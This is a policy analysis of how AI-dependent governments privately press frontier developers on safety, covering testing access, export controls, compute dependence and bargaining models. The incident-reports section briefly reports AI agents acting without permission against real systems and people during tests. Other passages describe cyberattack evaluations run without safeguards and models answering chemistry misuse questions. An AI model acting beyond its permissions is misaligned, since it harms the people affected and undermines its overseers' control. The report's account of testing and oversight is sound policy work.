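# How governments that rely on AI developers press them privately on safety

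## Which governments press AI developers, and what they ask for

A government presses an AI developer privately when it tries to change how the company trains, tests or releases its models without making the demand public. For example, a prime minister might call a chief executive, or officials might negotiate the terms of a testing agreement. Many of the governments that do this also want investment, computing capacity or models from the same companies, and few have laws that would let them give orders instead. This puts them in an awkward bargaining position, and they are exposed to the technology's dangers whether or not the talks succeed.

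### Frontier models and the states that do not build them

A frontier model is one that is among the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because models keep improving, legislators have tried to define the frontier by the amount of computation used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 counts a model as frontier if its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold of $10^{25}$, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk".

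Most developers, the companies that train the strongest models, are American or Chinese. The most important American ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London but American-owned. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also release general-purpose models, but according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), published estimates of their training computation fall below California's threshold. The paper uses "AI middle power" for places such as Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan, which host no frontier developer but have a large enough market or enough regional influence to affect how people use the models.

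These states still bear the risks. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce them, and the images can then appear in any country the model reaches. Models that can hack also create risks across borders. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could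 get them to do.

A few days earlier, a cyberattack had led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some online services down. Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, told MPs that AI tools had enabled it. His claim is weak evidence on its own. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) noted that he did not describe the attack or say whether AI had helped human hackers or acted alone, and that Downing Street's wording was more cautious. Burnham also said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, which is stronger evidence if accurate. The Canadian government and the European Commission were also recent targets.

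Governments have weak legal tools for dealing with these problems at their source. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Governments have set up bodies that can examine models, but almost none of these bodies has the power to act on what it finds, so governments make requests of developers instead.

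### Who presses whom

A dependent state is one that needs a developer's investment, computing capacity or models and cannot quickly replace them. In Canada, for example, Cohere's models are below the frontier, so a ministry that wants the strongest model available has to get it from a foreign company.

A developer's home state is the country whose law mainly governs it, which for most of the companies discussed here is the United States. A home state can intervene between a developer and other governments, as the White House did in September 2026 when it wanted a US review before AISI tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models (Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A home state can also depend on its own companies. The US government buys models that it does not build, though it has far more legal power and money to bargain with than the Canadian government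 has.

Private pressure is also called quiet engagement. In the summer of 2026, US officials were negotiating voluntary standards with developers for the release of advanced models, and outsiders learned of the talks from the Financial Times (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). Governments also press developers publicly, through statements, summonses, hearings or published findings. Burnham did this on 30 November 2026, when he told the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs, that developers should be open about risks and let independent experts check their work.

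Governments seek safety commitments, in which a developer promises to test, restrict, secure, monitor or report on its models. In a recent example, the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

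### What governments ask for

Governments usually ask first for testing access, which is permission for a government body to examine a model, normally before release, because they can say little about a model they have not examined. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised Britain this access under Rishi Sunak, who was Prime Minister until 2024. Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* lists the promise among the cases where governments influenced AI companies without legislation. The American counterpart of Britain's AISI is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It also works by voluntary agreement, and it concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It receives about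 $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Testing leads governments to ask developers to fix their safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep a model from helping with dangerous work. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that works with CAISI, published a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and ran about 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that the models often recognised that a question could be misused and in most cases answered it anyway. The result doesn't establish whether those answers would help anyone make a weapon, but it gives officials something more specific to raise with a developer than a general worry about misuse.

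Governments also ask developers for incident reports, because developers can see failures in their own systems that outsiders cannot. In July 2026, AISI and two developers each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during tests. AISI alone counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Even the strictest laws leave a gap. Neither California's statute nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to report near misses, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. A government can ask for those reports privately, but the developer has to agree. Developers do not always want outsiders to see much. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs who questioned Burnham on 30 November, complained that Anthropic had redacted a lot of the evidence an evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

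Governments also want developers to secure their model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This is probably the easiest request to make, since the company would also lose its main asset in a theft. The White House made the request in 2023 and had something to offer in return, since officials had already briefed leading laboratories on cybersecurity threats.

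Unlike other requests, limits on release or use cost a developer sales. A government may want a company to delay a model, offer it only to vetted customers, or keep its weights from public download. The 2023 commitments to the White House were vague about such limits. The companies promised red-teaming, in which people attack a model in search of dangerous behaviour, but the text did not explain how the results would affect a decision to release, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies also agreed to release model weights "only when intended", which lets them decide when to do so.

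### Pressure for fewer limits

A government can also press a developer to loosen its restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Global Network Initiative, a body concerned with free expression and privacy in technology, uses the word "jawboning" for informal coercion by threatening regulation or withholding benefits. It warns that officials can use jawboning to make companies change their models to suit a government's objectives.

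Officials may also try to protect developers from other governments. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the duties of CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They include evaluating models for national security risks and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A British or Australian official who compares notes with CAISI is therefore working with a fellow tester that also opposes some of the rules a foreign parliament might pass. "Pressure on safety" can mean pressure for or against safety measures, and since both sides appeal to security, the direction has to be judged by what a government asked the company to do.

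### From 2023 to December 2026

Seven companies gave voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Britain founded AISI the same year. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI (NIST, 2025). In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, President Donald Trump issued an executive order in June, and the talks on voluntary release standards became public in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered the September reports that AISI would not get new American models. The White House accord followed at the end of September, and CAISI had changed its name by October. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. On 3 December US officials and the signatories of the accord set dates for carrying it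 out.

### What outsiders can know about private talks

Known cases probably make private pressure look less effective than it is, because refusals are more likely than successes to become public. Suppose AISI finds a flaw in a safeguard, tells the developer, and the developer repairs it before release. Both may keep quiet, because the company doesn't want to advertise the flaw and the institute wants access to the next model. Some refusals stay hidden too, but after a refusal somebody may be angry or want help from a parliament or a newspaper, and a dispute is more newsworthy than a repair.

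The wish to claim credit, by contrast, can lead governments and companies to overstate what private pressure achieved. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November 2026. By Monday the Prime Minister's Office had publicised the calls in a press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), under a line about the Prime Minister pressing the leaders of AI laboratories on the risks. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reported that Amodei promptly endorsed Burnham's call for human control and said that he looked forward to working with Britain. A government gains by appearing to have influenced a powerful company, and the company gains by appearing responsible. If the company had already planned to do what the minister asked, neither has much reason to say so.

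Nobody outside the talks knows how large these two distortions are, so there is no good way to correct for them. Even the careful survey by Schwab and colleagues leaves out voluntary industry commitments, as well as defence and national security, where governments often do not publish their instruments and a missing document "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Much private pressure falls in the areas it omits.

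A claim that private pressure worked needs a documented request, a documented change, and a reason to think that the request caused the change. A letter, an official account of a meeting, testimony or detailed reporting can document the request if it shows what the government wanted and when. The change has to be in what the developer does. A signed commitment is evidence only of a promise, which the developer may not keep. For example, the signatories of the White House accord agreed on 3 December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This would count as a change only once an auditor was at work.

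It is hardest to show that government pressure caused a developer to act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, five days after the White House announced the commitments of July 2023. The timing is weak evidence that the announcement led to the launch, because four large companies are very unlikely to have agreed on a new organisation in five days. They may have founded it because of earlier talks with the White House, to get ahead of regulation, or because they wanted it anyway. Better evidence would be a developer that refused to do something until a government asked, or one that changed course while rivals that were not pressed did not.

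Burnham's weekend calls fall short of the standard much earlier. According to his office, he asked Amodei and Hassabis what they saw in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do, which are questions rather than demands. The release separately mentions a request that AI companies be transparent and responsible, and an offer of AISI's help in evaluating their models, but it reports no change by either company. Amodei had already called for independent evaluators in an essay that November, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) summarised, so the link to Burnham would be doubtful even if Anthropic let in more of them in 2027. Failing the standard means that a case is unproven, not that the pressure failed. Because so much of this happens in confidence, some of the unproven cases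 will be real successes.

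## What governments and AI developers need from each other

How hard a government can press a developer depends partly on what each would lose if they fell out. A dependent state could lose investment, computing power or models, and these losses differ mainly in how soon they would hurt. If a company drops a planned data centre, ministers lose an announcement and a town loses the jobs it expected. Software built on a model can stop working the same day the company switches the model off. Developers need electricity, building permission, capital and customers from governments, though they can usually get these from more than one government.

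### Investment

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated in June that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP. Ministers in other countries want some of that money for jobs, growth and local computing capacity. However, much of the investment they announce is only planned, and a company can drop it.

In September 2025 OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, agreed to set up "Stargate UK". The wording was much weaker than the publicity, saying that OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, possibly rising to 31,000 over time. OpenAI paused the plan in April 2026. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reported that there were no planning applications or building work for new capacity at Cobalt Park in north Tyneside, the only site Nscale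 had named. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* attached £31 billion to the project, but the article gave that figure for wider technology investment across Britain.

In October 2026, Microsoft pulled out of another British project, Nscale's planned £2 billion data centre at Loughton in Essex, where the date for grid power had slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). The plans had included 23,040 Nvidia chips, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). Nscale said it remained committed to the site, but Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, thought Microsoft's exit might threaten Nscale's stock-market listing.

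A government can start looking for another investor immediately, but a replacement data centre may take years because it will also need a grid connection. Anything already in operation will keep working in the meantime.

In return, developers mostly want electricity, permits and favourable rules. OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. The complaint about regulation was largely about copyright. In late March the government had adopted a holding position that barred open access to copyrighted works for AI training. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer of the British government, suspected that OpenAI was also reducing its risks before a stock-market listing and pressing ministers for clearer support. Lord Clement-Jones,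 a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable" and thought energy costs and overstretched global plans were more likely explanations. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI had publicly tied an investment to British policy, which gave it a way to press the government. Britain was also only one possible host, since OpenAI had Stargate projects in the United States and Norway.

Offices may tie a developer to a country more firmly than planned buildings do, because researchers are harder to move. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would get its largest research hub outside the United States, and when it paused Stargate UK it said it was still investing in British staff. But an office doesn't secure access to models. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) points out that Anthropic's London office gave Britain no protection when the company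 had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### Sovereign funds as shareholders

Some governments own a small part of a developer through a sovereign fund, which invests a state's money. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in a round led by the Singaporean fund GIC and the American firm Coatue. Singapore's Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority and Abu Dhabi's MGX also invested. MGX had already bought into OpenAI in 2024. Anthropic named these investors but didn't publish what each one paid. The round valued the company at $380 billion, so everyone who invested in it together got less than 8 percent.

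A small stake may bring little influence. Some shares carry no votes, and a board seat or access to internal information depends on the investor's contract. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala fund bought about $500 million of them. CNBC reported that the shares carried no votes and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. At that point Anthropic could still choose which states to accept as shareholders.

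A year later, Anthropic wanted Gulf investment more. In July 2025 WIRED published parts of a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He accepted that the decision would probably enrich dictators and wasn't happy about it. He still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, because they would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments.

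Amodei also described how a fund could gain influence without any votes. A company that hopes a fund will invest again will find the fund's requests harder to refuse. His answer was to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse them if they came.

A government could use the same influence to ask for more testing or better security. It would have to tell its fund to do this, though, and fund managers mainly want good returns. If many investors want to buy, a fund that attaches awkward conditions may lose its place in the funding round. Investors usually keep these conversations confidential, so a fund could raise safety concerns without outsiders hearing of it.

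A stock-market listing would probably weaken this kind of influence, because a listed company can raise money from anyone willing to buy its shares and so depends less on any one fund. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list within weeks and was worth nearly $1 trillion, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which cited the Financial Times. A 1 percent stake would therefore cost nearly $10 billion.

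If an AI developer listed its shares in the United States, large state holdings would become visible, because American securities rules require listed companies to disclose shareholders with more than 5 percent. The rules also limit a company's freedom to give only some shareholders information that could move the share price, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. Informally briefing a state that owns shares would therefore carry more legal risk. But a government's public criticism could lower the share price, which would give the company a new reason to avoid a quarrel.

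### Computing power

About 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The concentration is real, but the exact figure is unreliable because, although it appears in many places, it goes back to one estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 percent. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, although it believed the distribution was broadly representative. It has since retired the database.

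Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies also build data centres abroad, so a country can host many AI chips but control very few of them.

Britain hosts about 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 percent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The gap comes from the "control plane", the software through which a cloud company decides who can use which machine. If a British hospital rents chips in an Essex data centre from an American company, it reaches them through that company's software. The hospital can't use the chips if the company closes its account, even though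 they are still in Essex. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, warned that a decision by cloud companies or their governments could make the servers unusable.

Paying for the hardware does not necessarily fix this. Abu Dhabi has a working "sovereign AI cloud" with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. It keeps sensitive government data inside the emirate, but CNAS lists the American company Oracle as the operator.

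A state that ran its own servers would still need permission to run someone else's closed model on them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft University of Surrey paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access too, because the order applied to the models' supplier.

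Replacing foreign computing power takes years and a lot of money. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access* reports that Britain is investing £1.1 billion (a little over $1.4 billion) in computing equipment. That would buy between a quarter and a half of one such cluster. America's biggest technology companies spend more than Britain's £1.1 billion every day, based on the Carnegie figure.

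CNAS (2026) counted 16 governments backing sovereign AI projects in 2023, and 67 countries plus the European Union by mid-2026. Forty percent of the countries were backing only one project. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed money, though the totals mix roadmaps, contracts, budgets and actual spending. More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and most of those projects involve an American company.

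The Emirates have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and they have a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of one gigawatt at nearly $40 billion, so the full campus would cost nearly $200 billion, more than the Emirates have reportedly invested so far. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to invest more than $100 billion. The European Union wants to mobilise €200 billion, partly for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five gigafactories would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to Colossus 2, a single xAI site.

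A state can get a useful model much sooner than a frontier one. SK Telecom, with support from the South Korean government, trained a large model called A.X K1 from scratch in about four months, using at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a determined state can always build last year's model, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Such a model would keep many public services running, but it would not be the strongest available.

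Developers also need computing power, and Epoch AI thinks the leading ones may take a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years, so states with spare electricity, land or money have something to offer. But the Emirates' experience suggests that much of the bargaining happens with the developer's home state. The Emirates got American chips by accepting US export conditions and limits on cooperation with China, which a developer could not have waived.

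### Models for public services and cyber defence

Organisations in dependent states already use foreign models in their ordinary work. OpenAI and Britain have signed a memorandum of understanding that states their intention to cooperate on using frontier AI in public services. The Next Web cited hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in explaining why Britain was exposed to the June withdrawal. The harm from losing a model depends on the task. An office that uses a model to summarise letters can switch to a weaker one with some inconvenience, but a company that has built and tested its software around one model may have to test everything again.

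Cyber defence is harder because defenders have to keep up with attackers. In April 2026 officials from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury held urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed possible weaknesses in critical computer systems. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic's latest AI model* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that regulators also expected to brief major banks, insurers and exchanges. The officials needed to know what the model could find before somebody else used a similar one against British banks, so getting a model six months later would be much less useful to them.

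The best available substitute in July 2026 was probably Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough chips can download and run it, and no foreign government can switch off a copy already downloaded. AISI and CAISI tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test of 41 known browser weaknesses, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, but the best closed models did so about half the time.

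These tests measure how well models attack, and the American models ran without their safeguards. The results are still relevant to defence, because defenders also need to find weaknesses and work out which ones an attacker could exploit. K3 looks like a decent fallback for routine defensive work but a poor one for the hardest tasks. A lot of defensive work is routine, such as sorting logs and deciding which software to patch first. Most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, which a government can fix without a frontier model.

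Foreign users bring developers revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that American companies earn a growing share of their income abroad, which makes withdrawing from foreign markets expensive. This gives a large group of customers some protection against withdrawal, but it gives any one country much less. A ministry that cancels a contract may disrupt its own services before the developer notices the lost income.

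It also gives no protection from a home state that is willing to let its companies lose sales. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for twelve days before clearing it for public release on 9 July 2026, and that British access resumed on Washington's schedule. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, the developer wanted to sell and its government stopped it. A dependent state could have had excellent relations with both companies and still lost access.

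### Britain's review of losing access

In July 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that Britain might not be able to rely even on allies for important technologies. Its evidence included American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The MPs warned that foreign powers could cut off British scientists "at a whim" and asked for an overall plan, Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reported.

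The next month the Financial Times reported that the government was urgently assessing how a loss of access would affect Britain. According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work, had given the job to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Officials were to assess the damage to the economy and the risk to cyber security if Britain could not get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they expected to finish within weeks. A government source told the newspaper that even a few weeks without new models would hurt the economy.

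This source was anonymous and gave no figure, so the remark shows that officials were worried but not how large the loss would be. A proper estimate would have to separate late access to a new model from the loss of one already in use. If Britain gets a new model a month late, its companies fall behind foreign competitors for that month but can keep using their existing tools, whereas they lose work immediately if a model they already use disappears. The June 2026 loss was of the second, more damaging kind, and Britain's request for an exemption failed.

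Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging. The United States had tried to cut off foreigners and ended up cutting off Americans too, which he thought would make it more hesitant to do so again. He also warned that Washington could use access as leverage, and later events support the warning more than the encouragement. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for one of the models. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 first to vetted American organisations, Minval Politika reported. Once a company can choose its users this precisely, its home government can restrict foreigners with much less harm to Americans.

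### What each side can withhold

The table lists the home state separately because it can stop a sale that both the developer and the customer want. The timings are rough judgements, except those for withdrawn models and export licences, which are based on the events of June 2026.

| Who withholds | What they withhold | How soon it hurts | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or its investment partner | A data centre that is still a plan | Years | Ministers who announced it, and local workers |
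| Developer | A model already in use | The same day | Businesses and public services that use it; the developer loses income |
| Developer | Early access to a new model | Weeks | Government testers, cyber defenders and banks |
| Cloud company | Use of its servers in the country | The same day | Everyone whose software runs on them |
| Dependent state | Grid connections, planning permission or cheaper power | Months to years | The developer, unless it can build elsewhere; the state loses the investment |
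| Dependent state | Public contracts | Months for the developer, sooner for the service | The developer, usually only a little, and users of the service |
| Sovereign fund | Money for the next funding round | At the next round, and less after a listing | The developer, if other investors will not replace the money; the fund loses possible profits |
| Home state | Permission to export a model | Days | Foreign users and the developer, and domestic users if the company cannot separate them |

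## How dependence changes a bargain over safety

Threatening to withhold something works only if the other side needs it. Sociologists and economists have studied this kind of bargain for decades, mostly between individuals, trading nations, or polluters and regulators. Their models help explain why even a rich state may get little from a developer, and how it could get more. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

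### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person or group. It means little to call a company powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba} \qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

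A government depends more on a developer if it badly wants something the developer can provide, and less if it can get it elsewhere without too much trouble or expense. It can therefore depend heavily on a developer for one task and hardly at all for another. The developer also depends on the government to some extent, and whichever side depends less has a power advantage. If they depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a lot of power over the other.

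Power in this sense can exist without being used, and it becomes visible only when one side demands something the other doesn't want to do. A ministry that never makes an unwelcome request won't learn how much power it has, and outsiders can't tell from a friendly relationship which side would get its way in a disagreement.

Emerson identified four ways to make an unequal relationship more equal. The weaker side can want less, find other suppliers, make the stronger side want more from it, or join with others so that the stronger side has fewer alternatives. He thought prestige was especially useful for making the stronger side want more, because many people value it highly and the giver loses little by granting it. A prime minister who offers a chief executive a prominent place at a summit may gain some influence this way. Joining with others works only if the members act together. If Britain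 and Canada negotiate separately with a developer, the developer can still do without either of them.

The weaker side can also change its values so that giving in hurts less. For example, ministers might keep an investor by dropping a plan for binding rules, and later persuade themselves that the rules were a bad idea. They would then look like willing partners but be no better able to refuse the next demand.

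Two experiments on small groups gave some support to Emerson's account of dependence. People conformed more when they cared about belonging to the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results are only weak evidence about governments and companies.

The economist Albert Hirschman had already made a similar argument about states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He distinguished the supplies a country gets through trade from the influence it gains because its partners would suffer if the trade stopped. In the 1930s Germany bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and other small countries in south-eastern Europe. This trade mattered far less to Germany, so each of those countries had more to lose if it stopped.

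The economist Barry Eichengreen points out in an interest.co.nz essay on Hirschman's renewed relevance that countries now protect themselves by stockpiling rare earths and moving trade towards reliable partners. These measures work less well for AI, because a government can store chips and copies of open-weight models but not a closed model that runs only on someone else's servers.

### Splitting the gains from a deal

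Emerson's equations show which side has the advantage, but not what the two sides will agree to. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He started from what each side would get without a deal, its outside option, and set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as leaving no possible gain unused and treating two sides in identical positions the same. The only agreement that meets all his conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

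Suppose a deal between a dependent state and a developer is worth 100 in total. Without it, the state would keep 10 and the developer 40. If the state gets $x$ from the deal, it gains $x - 10$ and the developer gains $60 - x$. The product $(x - 10)(60 - x)$ is largest when $x = 35$, so the state gets 35 and the developer 65. Each side gains 25, but the developer ends up with nearly twice as much because it would have kept more without a deal.

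The state can benefit from a second supplier without buying anything from it. Suppose now that a second supplier raises the state's outside option to 30. The deal is then worth only 30 more than the two outside options combined. The sides split that gain equally, so the state gets 45 and the developer 55.

The developer's home state can block the deal. If it does so half the time, the dependent state averages 37.5, because it gets 45 when the deal goes through and its outside option of 30 when it doesn't. A contract may not protect the dependent state from this. Users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

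| Situation | State gets, on average | Developer gets, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No second supplier, no blocking | 35 | 65 |
| Second supplier, no blocking | 45 | 55 |
| No second supplier, home state blocks half the time | 22.5 | 52.5 |
| Second supplier, home state blocks only the first supplier, half the time | 37.5 | 47.5 |
| Second supplier, home state blocks both suppliers together, half the time | 27.5 | 47.5 |

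The second supplier adds 10 to the state's result when nobody blocks the deal, but 15 when the home state might block the first supplier. If one order can stop both suppliers, the second adds only 5. A British ministry that can choose between two American developers therefore has a useful alternative in a dispute with one of them, but much less protection in a dispute with Washington.

A government can take its share of the gain as safety, lower prices or a data centre. Ministers who care most about the data centre may have little leverage left to secure testing access. Even a deal that satisfies both sides may be bad for the public. Schmelzer (1997), in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*, applied Nash's bargaining solution to pollution and found that the negotiated level of emissions was higher than the efficient one when emissions could take any level in a continuous range.

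Nash's solution also assumes that each side knows what the other would get without a deal. In real talks, a developer can exaggerate how easily it could leave, and a minister who needs an announcement before an election may settle for less than half the gain from a deal.

### Promises made under threat of a law

A government can also improve its position by making refusal worse for the developer, for example by threatening to legislate. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements made under such a threat between regulators and polluters. A simplified version of their model works for AI too.

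Suppose a law would impose a safety standard with a stringency of 10, and that the cost to the developer is the square of the stringency. The law would then cost it 100. If the law will arrive with probability $p$, refusing a voluntary standard costs the developer $100p$ on average. It will accept a voluntary standard of stringency $s$ as long as

$$s^2 \le 100p, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le 10\sqrt{p}$$

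The government can get a stringency of up to 5 when $p = 0.25$, but only 2 when $p = 0.04$. *Voluntary approaches to environmental protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), an earlier working paper by the same economists, found that a regulator and a single firm could always reach an agreement that benefited both. The firm generally reduced pollution more when a law was more likely.

Segerson and Miceli took the probability of a law as given. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise it by working harder to persuade legislators. Their approach can be used to show how dependence weakens the threat of a law. Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the government, and that reaching a probability of $p$ takes staff time and political effort worth $200p^2$. The government maximises $100p - 200p^2$ by choosing $p = 0.25$.

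Now suppose the developer would respond to the law by cancelling an investment worth 84 to the government. The law would then be worth only 16, and the government's best choice would be $p = 0.04$. The strictest standard the developer would accept would fall from 5 to 2, even if the developer never mentioned the investment in the talks.

The government will also accept a weaker voluntary standard once it depends on the investment. Before then, it could expect a net benefit of 12.5 from trying to pass the law. If each unit of stringency is worth 10 to it, it would reject a voluntary standard below 1.25. With the investment at stake, the expected benefit of trying to pass the law falls to 0.32, so the government would accept almost any voluntary standard.

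Lobbying can weaken the threat further. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) models a polluter that gives legislators campaign contributions in return for a weaker law. A developer with local investments may not need to pay anyone, since workers and suppliers have their own reasons to oppose a law that might drive the developer away. But lobbying also costs money, and Glachant found that a firm might accept an agreement stricter than the law it expected in order to avoid that cost.

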